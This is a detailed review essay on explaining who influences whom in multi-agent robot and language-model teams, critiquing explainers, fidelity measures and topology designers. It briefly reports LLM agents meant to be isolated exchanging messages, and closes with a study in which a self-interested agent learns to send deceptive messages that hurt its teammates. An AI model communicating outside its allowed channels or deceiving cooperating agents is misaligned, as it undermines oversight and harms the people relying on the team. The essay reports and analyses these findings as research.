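where a is the receiver's largest weight. So D doesn't change at all until one sender has more than half the weight. These are the values for a receiver in a team of four, and the last column will matter shortly:

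| Weights | Entropy | D_i | Sum of squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25** | 1.386 | 2 | 0.25 |
| **0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1** | 0.940 | 2.8 | 0.52 |
| **0.5, 0.5, 0, 0** | 0.693 | 2 | 0.50 |
| **1, 0, 0, 0** | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If a robot starts with equal weights and learns to ignore two senders, the entropy of its weights halves but the distance stays at 2. If its weights change from those in the second row to those in the third, the entropy falls and the distance also falls, from 2.8 to 2.

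Kailas and colleagues say that D has no slope close to equal weights, and give this as a reason to train on entropy instead. But the flat region is large. If we drew a receiver's weights at random, with every list that sums to 1 equally likely, D would be at its minimum 25% of the time in a team of three, 50% in a team of four, 69% in a team of five and more than 99.99% in a team of twenty. The theory may still describe their robots if the penalty was strong enough to push most receivers' largest weight above one half, which a histogram of the trained weights would show.

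Applying the attention weights twice is a simpler explanation and may account for more. The trained network already multiplies each message by its attention weight. If the evaluation then scales each message by the link's value in the explanation, AttentionExplainer applies the weight a second time, and a message with a weight of 0.25 is scaled to 0.0625 of its original size. The paper defines the graphs only by their adjacency matrices, so the exact calculation may differ, but scaling messages this way is common.

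In that case, if all four senders send the same thing, the sum of squared weights is the fraction of the combined message that the explanation keeps. With equal weights, the explanation passes on 25% of the signal and the complement 75%, so the complement reproduces the output better. When one sender has all the weight, the explanation passes on everything and the complement nothing. AttentionExplainer's scores would therefore rise as the weights became more concentrated, including in the region where D is flat, even if the four messages were interchangeable.

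The improvement would still have some value, because a robot that gives all its weight to one sender uses only that sender's message. The higher score would show that the robot now uses fewer messages, but we would need another test to find out whether a different message would have changed its action.

### How far can we trust fidelity?

Measuring fidelity also gives the network input unlike any in its training, a weakness that Lowe and colleagues noted in replacing messages with zeros. The robots trained only on complete graphs with every link at full strength. The weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a complement with link values of 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, a graph no robot encountered in training.

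Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters. They took graphs whose correct explanation is known and damaged it by varying amounts, removing correct links and adding wrong ones. A good measure should fall steadily as the damage grows, which would give a rank correlation of −1 between the score and the damage. They also tested a gentler measure, which removes only about 10% of the explanation's links at a time, or keeps the whole explanation and about 90% of the other links, and averages over 50 random draws. The correlations for delta fidelity were as follows, for two common types of GNN:

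| | GCN, standard | GCN, gentler | GIN, standard | GIN, gentler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tree-Cycles** | 0.105 | −0.990 | −0.286 | −1.000 |
| **Tree-Grid** | −0.781 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **BA-2motifs** | −0.990 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| **MUTAG (molecules)** | −0.105 | −1.000 | −0.990 | −1.000 |

Standard delta fidelity worked well in some cases and was nearly useless in others, and you can't tell which from the score alone. The gentler version was almost perfect in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues think this may be because GIN doesn't suit that task.

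A small team would need an adapted version. Five robots have only 25 links, counting each robot's link to itself, and 10% of a five-link explanation is half a link. Removing one randomly chosen link at a time and averaging the results would be close to the same idea. Another option is to adapt the network to incomplete graphs. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, a 2026 paper on GNNs that produce their own explanations, found that slightly adapting the final classifier reduced the problem, which suggests that unfamiliar input had caused much of the drop in fidelity. For robots, the equivalent would be to fine-tune a copy of the policy's last layers on masked graphs before scoring the explanations.

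Fidelity also doesn't account for an explanation's size. Zheng and colleagues point out that the whole graph gets a perfect score as its own explanation, and their gentler version of fidelity doesn't fix this. Among Kailas and colleagues' explainers, AttentionExplainer's link values always add up to 4 out of a possible 16 in a team of four, because each robot's shares sum to 1. GNNExplainer's values can add up to anything from 0 to 16, limited only by its penalty on size. None of the four measures records size, so GNNExplainer's lead on delta fidelity in the first experiment could partly reflect larger explanations. This would be easy to check by giving every explainer the same number of links.

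Positive fidelity is also hard to compare between teams trained with and without the penalty. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, warn that scores based on raw outputs become unreliable when comparing different networks, because their outputs can have different scales. A team that reacts more strongly to everything will have higher positive fidelity even if its explanations are no better. I would therefore trust the change in ranking more than the size of AttentionExplainer's improvement, because the ranking compares explainers on the same team, so differences of scale mostly cancel out.

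Proszewska and Siddharth propose a broader set of measures, including whether explanations stay similar after small changes to the graph and across random initialisations. Kailas and colleagues measured neither. Comparing initialisations would be especially useful with the entropy penalty. If two teammates send nearly the same information, the penalty pushes a robot to pick one, and another training run might pick the other. Each graph would look clean and score well, so someone who saw only one would wrongly conclude that one teammate was essential and the other useless.

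### Actions, outcomes and changed policies

All four measures compare a robot's outputs at one time step and then average over many steps, which can hide the moments that matter most. If a message has a positive fidelity of 0.6 for the 3 steps when a robot passes through the gap and 0 for the other 117, the average is 0.015. A small change in output can also cause a crash, while a large one can be harmless. A more practical test would run whole episodes with only the explanation's links and count successes and collisions. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does something similar for teams of language models, judging smaller graphs by how well the team still does its task.

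Outcomes also matter because nearly every team hit the wall in every episode of the passage task. Someone debugging such a team would want to know which message, if any, led a robot into the wall, and an average over all time steps can't show that.

The entropy penalty changes the team as well as the explanation. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, added the same kind of penalty to text classifiers. Mild penalties brought the attention weights closer to the words people had highlighted, but the results were very sensitive to λ. In one example, a strong penalty put all the attention on a single word in each of two sentences, and the word in the first sentence was "with". On that dataset the classifier's F-score also fell, from 0.815 to about 0.793.

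Attention had therefore become concentrated, but not on the informative words, and the same could happen to robots. A robot can satisfy the penalty completely by attending only to its own message, which in these tasks would leave it unaware of its teammates, or by attending to one sender when it needs two. The task reward discourages both, but a large λ can outweigh it. Kailas and colleagues report a single value of λ for each task. Training with several values would show where the explanation scores level off and where the reward begins to fall. One could then choose the smallest penalty that makes the weights readable.

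Whether the changed policy is a problem depends on the purpose. A designer who wants a readable team can train with the penalty and deploy the result, since the weights then describe the team in use. But retraining an existing team with the penalty produces a second team, whose graph might tell us little about the first. The four robots in the passage task show how different the second team can be.

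### Other explainers for teams

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) assigns credit for outcomes to agents instead of links. It replaces an agent's actions with alternatives, simulates how the others would respond, and compares the results. It then divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds agents in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. Trying every order becomes infeasible for large teams, so MACIE samples some of them. It averaged 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor across four scenarios ranging from cooperative to competitive.

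An agent's credit doesn't show how it influenced its teammates. Robot 2 may get a lot of credit for finding the landmark itself, even if none of its messages mattered. But Shapley values could also be calculated for links, and they would handle redundant messages better than removing one link at a time. If cars 2 and 3 both warn car 1 of a stalled car, removing either message changes nothing. Shapley values average each message's effect over the two orders in which the messages can be added. In each order, the message added first makes car 1 brake and the second adds nothing, so each message gets half the credit.

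None of these methods has yet been tested on a team whose true links are known. Ying and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues both checked their explainers against graphs with planted answers, and a similar test for robots looks feasible. One could hide a goal's position from robot 1, reveal it to exactly one teammate, which varies from episode to episode, and have the other teammates send messages unrelated to the goal. A working explainer should pick out the link from the informed teammate. The test would also show whether the entropy penalty makes robot 1 concentrate on that link or on another one.

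## Do the same answers hold when the agents are language models?

Language models work on a problem as a team by sending each other text. On an arithmetic word problem, for example, a math solver, a mathematical analyst, a programmer and an inspector might each write an answer, some after reading what others wrote. All four can be the same model with different instructions. Researchers usually freeze the language models and train only a topology designer, a small model that chooses the graph of who sends to whom. They train the designer on whether the team's final answer is right.

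When the agents are language models, g_ij = 1 means that agent i's prompt includes agent j's reply word for word. The messages are not combined into one vector, and senders do not get attention weights. A language model does have attention weights for the words in its prompt, but none of the methods below builds its graph from them. The topology designer sets the number on each link, which is usually the probability that it will include that link.

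People can read the messages language models send each other, so they don't have to work out what a list of 32 numbers stands for. But reading the messages doesn't show whether one agent influenced another. If the programmer writes 49 and the inspector then writes 49, the inspector may have copied the answer or worked it out independently.

The drawn graph can also differ from how the agents actually communicate. Within a round, each agent replies only after the agents it hears from, so if the links form a loop, the software drops some of them. In each of four worked examples from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the graph had six links, but only three carried messages within the round. At the end, a separate agent reads all the replies and decides, so even an agent with no links can change the final answer. Agents may also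 find routes that nobody designed. The evaluation group METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

### G-Designer proposes a graph for each question

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *G-Designer*, use a GNN to propose links:

1. A small text model turns each agent's role, tools and underlying model into 384 numbers. It does the same for the question, which becomes an extra node linked to every agent.
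2. The researchers supply a simple starting graph, which was a chain in their experiments.
3. A two-layer GNN computes a mean and a spread for each agent, and the system draws a random vector h_i from them.
4. For every pair of agents, a small network takes both vectors and the question's vector and produces a score. Adding noise and dividing by a temperature of 0.01 pushes the result close to 0 or 1, much as in Gumbel-softmax.
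5. A clean-up step looks for a simpler table that stays close to both these results and the starting chain.
6. The team answers the question over three rounds. The system tries ten sampled graphs and uses REINFORCE to make the graphs that led to right answers more likely.

Training takes only 40 or 80 questions. The designer is then fixed and produces a new graph for each question in one pass. That graph stays the same while the team works on the question.

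The clean-up step penalizes the sum of the table's singular values, which favours simple, repetitive tables. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making the graph sparse, but a repetitive table can be full of links. With five agents, a table of 25 ones has a penalty of 5, while a chain with only four links has a penalty of 4. The penalty alone gives little reason to expect few links, or to assume that the remaining links are necessary.

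The researchers tested teams of five GPT-4 agents on six benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), HumanEval (short Python functions that must pass tests), AQuA (algebra), and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP. G-Designer averaged 89.84%, compared with 86.55% for a complete graph and 82.92% for a chain. Without the question node, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.0% to 90.3%, which is good evidence that fitting the graph to the question helps. The evidence from MMLU is weaker, because G-Designer beat a random graph by 0.74 points, or about one of the 153 test questions.

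When the task was to write a function that returns the length of a string, G-Designer cut the five agents to two, an algorithm designer that sends messages to a programmer. Using fewer agents looks sensible for an easy task, but the remaining link doesn't show that the programmer needed the designer's message. A GPT-4 programmer could probably have written this function alone.

### AgentPrune deletes links from a dense graph

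Several of the same researchers took the opposite route. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, present AgentPrune, which starts from a dense graph that someone else has designed and gives each link one trainable number. Some links carry messages within a round, and others carry them from one round to the next. AgentPrune samples M graphs, runs the team on each, and adjusts the numbers in the direction

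(1/M) Σ_k φ(G_k) ∇ log p(G_k),

where p(G_k) is the probability of sampling graph G_k and φ(G_k) is the score of the team's answer with it. After five or ten questions, AgentPrune deletes the links with the smallest numbers all at once and uses the remaining graph for every later question. Like CommFormer's graph, this one can't show which links matter for a particular question.

On HumanEval, adding AgentPrune to an older system called GPTSwarm cut the cost from $57.49 to $29.80, while accuracy rose from 84.49% to 84.96%. On MMLU, it cut the cost by about half, and accuracy fell by 0.93 points.

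Zhang and colleagues argue that dense graphs contain many useless messages. When they randomly removed 10% to 30% of the links from two dense hand-made graphs with four GPT-3.5 agents, accuracy on MMLU rose by up to 2.83%. Their formal definition of redundancy requires much less than this experiment showed. A graph is redundant if some subgraph scores at least as well, and the notation allows the subgraph to be the whole graph, so every graph qualifies. Requiring a smaller subgraph wouldn't help much, because four agents have 12 possible links and therefore 4,096 subgraphs, and with noisy scores some would match the full graph by luck.

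### A diffusion model turns noise into a graph

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and cleaning it up step by step. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, do the same with adjacency matrices. Their system, GTD, works as follows:

1. Run standard graphs, such as chains, stars and complete graphs, on 50 questions, and record the accuracy and cost of each.
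2. Train a small GNN, called the proxy, to predict accuracy and cost from the graph and the question.
3. Take only the best graphs, write each link as 1 and each missing link as −1, and blur the table with random noise ε: A_t = √ᾱ_t A_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. As t grows, ᾱ_t falls toward 0 and the noise takes over. Train a generator to recover the original table A_0.
4. For a new question, start from pure noise and clean it up over 50 steps. At each step, sample five candidate graphs from the generator's guess and continue from the one with the best predicted accuracy, after subtracting predicted cost.

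With GPT-4o-mini agents, GTD scored 94.14% on GSM8K, compared with 87.45% for a single agent. Choosing among the candidates at random instead of using the proxy's predictions lowered the score to 89.65%, and skipping the choice lowered it to 88.42%. So the proxy accounts for most of the gain. A link is in the final graph mainly because the proxy predicted that the whole graph would do well. Nobody measured what any one link contributed.

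The four agents in each arithmetic team all had the same role, like CommFormer's identical marines, so there is no reason to look for a special relation between, say, agents 2 and 4.

### Graph-GRPO gives credit to individual links

G-Designer and AgentPrune both reward every link in a graph equally when the team's answer is right. *Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any graph succeeds on an easy question, so training reinforces useless links along with useful ones. On a very hard question every graph fails, and training does not improve the graphs.

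Their method numbers the agents and allows links only from earlier to later ones. For each question it samples 16 graphs, including each link at random with its current probability, and runs the team on all of them. A link's score is the success rate of the graphs that contain it:

S_ij = (number of right answers with link ij) / (number of graphs with link ij).

The method then subtracts the average score of all the links and divides by their spread:

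A_ij = (S_ij − μ) / σ.

Training makes links with a positive A_ij more likely and links with a negative A_ij less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. If all 16 graphs succeed, every link scores 1, every A_ij is 0, and nothing changes. If a link appears in eight graphs and six of those succeed, the link scores 0.75. Training makes that link more likely if the average link scores 0.6.

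This comes much closer to measuring influence than an ordinary link probability. Because the method includes each link independently at random, it is running something like a randomized experiment. If q is the probability of including a link, then on average

S_ij − (overall success rate) = (1 − q) × (success rate with the link − success rate without it).

Suppose a link raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.75. If the link is present in half of the graphs (q = 0.5), its score will be 0.125 above the overall rate. If it is present in 90% of them (q = 0.9), its score will be only 0.025 above. The scores of links that are nearly always present therefore understate their effects. Comparing the success rates of graphs with and without each link would fix this.

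Sixteen graphs is also a small sample. If the agents answer a question correctly half the time whatever the graph, a link that appears in eight graphs will score 0.5, give or take 0.18, by chance. Dividing by the spread then inflates these differences to about +1 and −1. Training on many questions averages much of this noise out, but the scores from one question are weak evidence about its links.

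GPT-3.5 agents averaged 92.49% on three benchmarks when each link got its own credit, compared with 90.67% when every link in a graph got the same credit. Cang and colleagues think shared credit leaves "freeloader" links in the graph. Counting the links in both versions would test this.

Scoring links one at a time also treats the pair as the basic unit of collaboration. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperAgent* that a mathematician, a programmer and a validator working on one subtask form a single group, which separate links break up. Their system joins all three with one "hyperedge". A drawing of these groups shows which agents worked together, but not who sent what to whom.

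### E2-Explainer removes a link and runs the team again

The methods so far choose links. E2-Explainer, published in August 2026, takes a finished graph and looks for the links that the team's answer depends on. GNNExplainer does this for ordinary GNNs by adjusting links with gradients, but a team that exchanges text has no gradient to follow. E2-Explainer reruns the team instead:

1. Take 40 questions from a benchmark, and let G-Designer produce a graph for each.
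2. For each link, run the team five times with the full graph and five times with that link blocked.
3. Compute how much the share of right answers falls without the link. If it rises, record 0.
4. Group the five final answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups' shares, which is 0 when all five agree. Compute how much the entropy rises without the link, divide by log 5, and again replace negative values with 0.
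5. Score the link as 0.8 times the change in correctness plus 0.2 times the change in consistency.
6. Keep the links with the highest scores, and drop the agents whose links score lowest. The standard setting removes 25% of the links and 20% of the agents, rounded up.
7. Train a small network to predict which links and agents to keep from the question, the roles and the graph.

Suppose the team gets four of five answers right with a link and two of five without it, so the change in correctness is 0.4. With the link, four answers agree and one differs, so the entropy is 0.50. Without it, the answers split into groups of two, two and one, and the entropy is 1.05. The change in consistency is 0.55 / 1.61 = 0.34, so the link's score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.39.

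Step 7 saves a lot of computation. Scoring a graph with six links takes 60 runs of the team, but the trained network produces its output in one pass and doesn't require the correct answer.

The scores are noisy because the runs with and without the link are independent. If the team gets a question right half the time regardless of the link, five runs with the link will beat five without it by chance 38% of the time, giving a useless link a positive score. On questions the team always gets right, every link scores zero. On questions it always gets wrong, the links' scores can differ only through the change in consistency, which adds at most 0.2. Replacing negative values with 0 also gives a harmful link the same score as a useless one, so the ranking can't show which messages misled the team.

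The score also measures the effect on the final answer, not on the agent that receives the message. A message can completely change the inspector's reply without changing the final agent's answer. Because E2-Explainer removes one link at a time, two links that carry the same information can both score zero.

### Fewer tokens, but mostly because of fewer agents

The E2-Explainer paper tests the trained network on graphs from four topology designers. ARG-Designer builds a graph one agent and link at a time, and OFA-MAS combines several specialised graph generators. All the agents are copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so stronger models might use their links differently. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks, and the "per question" column recomputes the change so that every test question counts equally:

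| | Before | After | Change per benchmark | Change per question | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ARG-Designer** | 88.00 | 88.44 | +0.44 | −0.46 | −20.1% |
| **OFA-MAS** | 89.41 | 89.94 | +0.53 | −0.43 | −25.6% |
| **AgentPrune** | 89.51 | 90.09 | +0.58 | +0.46 | −24.9% |
| **G-Designer** | 89.63 | 90.71 | +1.09 | +0.50 | −25.1% |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The drop in token use is the most solid result, because it occurred in all 24 combinations of designer and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 16 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in seven.

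Whether accuracy rose on average depends on whether we weight benchmarks or questions equally. The headline gains of 0.44 to 1.09 points give every benchmark equal weight, although the benchmarks range from 124 questions (HumanEval) to 1,319 (GSM8K). With ARG-Designer's graphs, E2-Explainer gained 2.48 points on HumanEval (about three problems) and lost 2.24 points on GSM8K (about 30). If every question counts equally, accuracy rose slightly for two designers and fell slightly for the other two. Accuracy therefore roughly held, but these results don't show that removing links improved it.

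The teams also did no better than one agent. A single Qwen3-8B that wrote out its reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, averaged 88.42%. ARG-Designer's teams averaged 88.00%, and E2-Explainer only brought them level with the single agent. A single agent that answered several times and took the most common answer got 88.76%. The links that preserve these teams' performance are therefore weak evidence of useful coordination.

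Removing only links saved few tokens. Deleting 25%, 50% and 75% of the links in G-Designer while keeping all its agents cut token use by 1.7%, 2.2% and 5.3%. The saving reached 25.1% when E2-Explainer also removed 20% of the agents (one agent in a team of four or five). Each remaining agent still has to reason and write a reply, even if it receives no messages. Removing more agents risked lowering accuracy, which fell by 6.52 points on HumanEval when E2-Explainer removed 40% of them.

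### How many of the links are redundant?

E2-Explainer argues that even learned graphs contain many links that do nothing. In its experiments, randomly deleting between 5% and 80% of the links in G-Designer's graphs, ten times at each level, usually reduced accuracy on MMLU and HumanEval. Only a few deletions preserved or raised it. The same happened with OFA-MAS graphs. The paper concludes that good smaller graphs exist but are hard to find by chance.

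The results also fit a simpler explanation, that most links help a little and the scores are noisy. One MMLU question changes the score by 0.65 points, and the agents' replies vary from run to run, so a few of the 160 random deletions would probably beat the original graph by luck. Random deletions helped in the AgentPrune experiment, but those graphs were dense and hand-made. A trained designer has already left out many links, so the remaining ones are more likely to matter. The two experiments also used different models.

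The better evidence for redundancy comes from letting E2-Explainer choose which links to delete. After it deleted 75% of the links and kept all the agents, average accuracy was 90.13%, compared with 89.63% before. Accuracy fell a little on four benchmarks and rose on HumanEval and AQuA, by 4.77 points on AQuA. Since random deletions usually hurt accuracy, this suggests that E2-Explainer finds the less important links better than chance. It also suggests that these teams work largely as a set of separate attempts. The final agent reads every reply, so it can compare the answers even if the agents barely communicate with one another.

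Both parts of the score seem to be needed. On MMLU, E2-Explainer got 79.74% with both, 77.78% with correctness alone and 75.82% with consistency alone, while the original graphs got 78.65%. The full version beat the original graphs by less than two questions, so this is only modest support for the method.

### Reading the transcripts

E2-Explainer traces an error from agent to agent, which is possible because the messages are text. In one SVAMP problem, Dave has 59 files and 15 apps on his phone, deletes some of each, and has 30 files and 12 apps left. The question is how many apps he deleted. The mathematical analyst mistook the files for apps and answered 59 − 12 = 47. The programmer and the inspector read that reply and also answered 47. The math solver, working alone, got 3, but the final agent went with the majority.

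After E2-Explainer removed the programmer, the team answered 3. This doesn't show that the programmer had been spreading the error. The analyst, who made the mistake first, received only the question in both runs, so removing the programmer can't have caused the analyst's right answer in the second run. The researchers warn that the two runs are independent, so a single example can't show what one removal did.

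A second example is more convincing because the mathematician's input did change between the runs. An MMLU question asks who uses a "paddy wagon", and the right answer is a police officer. In the full team, a knowledgeable expert linked the phrase to the police, and the mathematician read this and answered correctly. Without the expert, the mathematician took it to mean a wagon for rice and chose "rice farmer". The historian read the mathematician's reply and agreed. The final agent also chose rice farmer, although two other agents had answered correctly on their own. Running each version twenty times would show how often the expert's message changes the answer.

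### The same agents with and without communication

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, study the broader question of how communication as a whole affects each agent. They give the same agents the same questions with and without communication. Their teams combine four open models with five prompt styles, and use fixed graphs rather than learned ones. In a chain, each agent reads all the earlier replies. In a hub-and-spoke graph, only the hub reads the other agents' replies.

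Average accuracy can change little even when many agents change their answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, connecting agents in a chain raised their accuracy by only 0.62 points. But 31.73% of the agents that were right on their own became wrong in the chain, and 9.49% of those that were wrong became right.

Not all of this is influence, because a language model can give a different answer when asked again. The hub-and-spoke graph provides a rough baseline, since nearly all its agents receive no messages:

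| | Right to wrong, hub-and-spoke | Right to wrong, chain | Wrong to right, hub-and-spoke | Wrong to right, chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **TruthfulQA** | 23.1% | 31.7% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 17.1% | 21.5% | 12.7% | 21.8% |
| **TriviaQA** | 6.3% | 7.1% | 15.9% | 35.1% |
| **GSM8K** | 6.0% | 6.1% | 24.9% | 54.5% |

On TruthfulQA, most of the agents that went from right to wrong in the chain would probably have done so anyway, and the messages account for roughly 9 of the 32 points. On GSM8K, the chain corrected more than twice as many wrong answers as chance did and made hardly any right answers wrong. The difference may arise because a wrong sum is easy to spot once someone shows the working, whereas a popular misconception can sound convincing.

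Huang and colleagues use the paired runs to estimate how much to trust a team's answer. For each question, they build one graph from the run with communication and another from the run without it. The nodes are agents, and the links record which agents could read which others and how often two agents are right or wrong together on similar questions. A GNN turns each graph into a vector. A small network then uses both vectors and their difference to predict whether the team's answer is right.

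The second graph added little. The score is how often the system gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The graph with communication scored 81.25% on its own, and adding the graph without communication raised this to 81.89%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs. The complete system reached 83.61%, mostly because of other changes.

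These pairs measure the total effect of communication on an agent, which a drawing of a learned graph can't show, but they don't attribute it to individual links. E2-Explainer does attribute effects to links, but only those on the final answer. The two could be combined by blocking one link, running the team many times, and comparing the receiver's replies with those from repeated runs of the unchanged team. Any difference beyond the normal variation between runs would be that link's influence.

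## Can a readable graph help people find faults or understand a team?

Researchers have mostly judged explainers by how much removing links changes a network's output or a team's score. Someone who runs a fleet of robots would care more about whether a graph helps them find the robot causing trouble or predict what the team will do next.

### What people ask for

To find out what experts would want explained, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four people who work on warehouse robots, mining vehicles or computer games, and had ten experts fill in a questionnaire. The questionnaire included simple automatic explanations, such as that another path would cost more. Several experts objected that these focused on a single agent or a pair. They wanted to know which agents were critical and which others those agents had affected.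 Experts also described bad behaviour as a cascade from one core event, such as a robot blocking a path and delaying a second robot, which then delays a third.

Kailas and colleagues cite this study as a reason to look for influential links. That is fair, although the experts worked with path-planning algorithms rather than learned policies, and they described what they would like without testing it. A communication graph would also answer only some of their questions. Of the study's 44 example explanations, only six are about how the agents' plans affect one another, and most of the others are about the map, the objective or the algorithm.

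### Finding a faulty traffic light

Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, tested whether learned link probabilities can help find a misbehaving agent. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction in a simulated grid of 25 or 100 junctions. The agents use BayesG, which learns a probability for each link and penalizes moving it away from a preset value. After training, Murimi made 10%, 20% or 30% of the junctions faulty in one of four ways: a faulty junction was stuck on one light setting, got reversed queue readings, got noisy readings, or joined other faulty junctions in holding the same setting.

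BARD-MARL gives each junction a suspicion score as follows:

1. Sort all the observations into eight groups, and draw a policy graph for each junction. Each node is an observation group paired with an action, and the arrows show which pair followed which. This graph describes one junction's behaviour over time, so it is not a communication graph.
2. Compute about 19 numbers from the junction's behaviour, such as the size of its policy graph, its average reward and how often it repeats its favourite action.
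3. Measure how far the junction's link probabilities are from the preset value of 0.2, and record their mean and spread.
4. Give all these numbers to Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points that are easy to separate from the rest as suspicious.

The distance in step 3, k_i, is the KL penalty from BayesG's own training, added up over junction i's neighbours and averaged over time steps.

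The table shows detection scores, averaged over the three fault rates. A score is the chance that the detector ranks a random faulty junction as more suspicious than a random working one, so guessing scores 0.5. The "averaged" detector gives equal weight to k_i and to a suspicion score based only on behaviour, instead of following step 4.

| | 25 junctions, reversed readings | 25 junctions, all four faults | 100 junctions, reversed readings | 100 junctions, all four faults |
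| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Behaviour alone** | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.503 | 0.701 |
| **Link probabilities alone** | 0.719 | 0.467 | 0.331 | 0.340 |
| **Both, as in step 4** | 0.636 | 0.581 | 0.571 | 0.727 |
| **Both, averaged** | 0.752 | 0.510 | 0.388 | 0.566 |
| **Unusual observations alone** | 0.620 | 0.462 | 0.628 | 0.663 |

Adding link probabilities to behavioural evidence improves fault detection very little, raising the average score by 0.002 on the small grid and 0.026 on the large one. They help most with reversed readings on the small grid, where the averaged detector beats behaviour alone by 0.163. But on the large grid, the same detector does worse than guessing on that fault. The small-grid scores are also noisy, because a 10% fault rate leaves only two or three faulty junctions to find.

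The detector in step 4 did best on the large grid with 10% of junctions faulty, where it scored 0.982 for stuck junctions and the same for coordinated ones. Murimi told it how many junctions were faulty, and of the ten it flagged, about 7.6 were faulty in the stuck case and 7.8 in the coordinated case. Using behaviour alone worked nearly as well on these two faults, averaging 0.895 and 0.880 over the three fault rates, compared with 0.905 and 0.889 for both kinds of evidence. A junction that never changes its lights is easy to spot from its actions, so these cases don't show that the communication graph is useful.

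On the large grid, link probabilities alone score between 0.331 and 0.348 for all four faults, although the faults are very different. Perhaps k_i mostly reflects where a junction is. It is a sum over neighbours, so if every link has a probability of 0.5, a corner junction with two neighbours gets 0.45 and an inner junction with four gets 0.89. If Murimi put the faults at the same junctions each time, the scores would then hardly depend on the kind of fault. Dividing k_i by the number of neighbours would test this.

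Murimi also tried cutting the links to flagged junctions. This didn't reliably improve traffic, and in one case with noisy readings it made traffic significantly worse.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, come closer to what Brandao's experts wanted. They attack one agent, then try to identify it and trace how the failure spread. Their method needs no messages between agents, so the arrows in its "contagion graph" represent estimated influence, not communication.

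The method first monitors each agent separately by changing its observation slightly and checking whether its policy responds much less smoothly than usual. The first agent to cross a threshold on this measure is the initial suspect, but a sensitive teammate can cross it before the agent that caused the problem. In one episode, agent 3 was attacked from step 5 to step 8, but the alarm went off for agent 1 at step 7.

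The method therefore works backwards from the suspect i. For each other agent j, it adds up how abnormal j's own policy was at recent steps, counting only the steps at which

D_ij = gᵀ H g > 0.

Here g and H are the first and second derivatives of i's critic with respect to j's action, with the sign reversed so that higher means worse. A positive D_ij means the harm to i grows faster the further j's action moves in the harmful direction. The method then moves to the agent with the highest total and repeats the search from there. In the example, it correctly ended at agent 3.

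Across two tasks and two training algorithms, tracing backwards from the first alarm found the attacked agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of episodes. The first alarm alone identified it in 84.0% to 99.1%, so tracing added between 0.3 and 4.7 points. When the first alarm was wrong, tracing corrected it 40% to 71% of the time.

Shefin and colleagues also tested the influence estimates, which few studies of communication graphs have done. They attacked the same agent in the same episode at a step when its estimated influence on a teammate was high, and again when it was low. In a navigation task, the attack at the high-influence step destabilised the teammate for longer in 71% to 82% of pairs. In StarCraft, it did so in 55% to 60% of pairs, not much better than chance. The estimates depend on a critic, as I2C's links do, and the method assumes that only one agent fails.

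### A link can carry a false message

An agent can also harm its team by sending false information. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to explore a grid or reach separate goals, with a GNN combining their messages. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and kept the other agents' networks fixed. Training adjusted the new agent's parameters θ in the direction

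E[ Σ_j ∇_θ log π_j(a_j | z) · A_n ],

where π_j(a_j | z) is the probability of agent j's action given what all the agents observe, and A_n measures how much better than expected things went for the new agent, n. The sum includes the teammates' actions, which depend on θ through the messages. So the new agent learns to send whatever makes its teammates act to its advantage. Nothing in its objective mentions deception or harming the team.

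The table shows average returns per agent:

| | Exploring a grid | Exploring one half | Reaching goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Original team** | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| **Teammates, new agent silent** | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| **Teammates, new agent sending** | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| **New agent, silent** | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| **New agent, sending** | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |

Sending messages raised the new agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112%, and lowered its teammates' returns. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the teammates continue training, the teammates recovered nearly all their losses, and the new agent ended up worse off than when it had been silent. In a version where the new agent explored a separate area and didn't compete with the others, its messages made no difference. This is good evidence that competition causes the deception.

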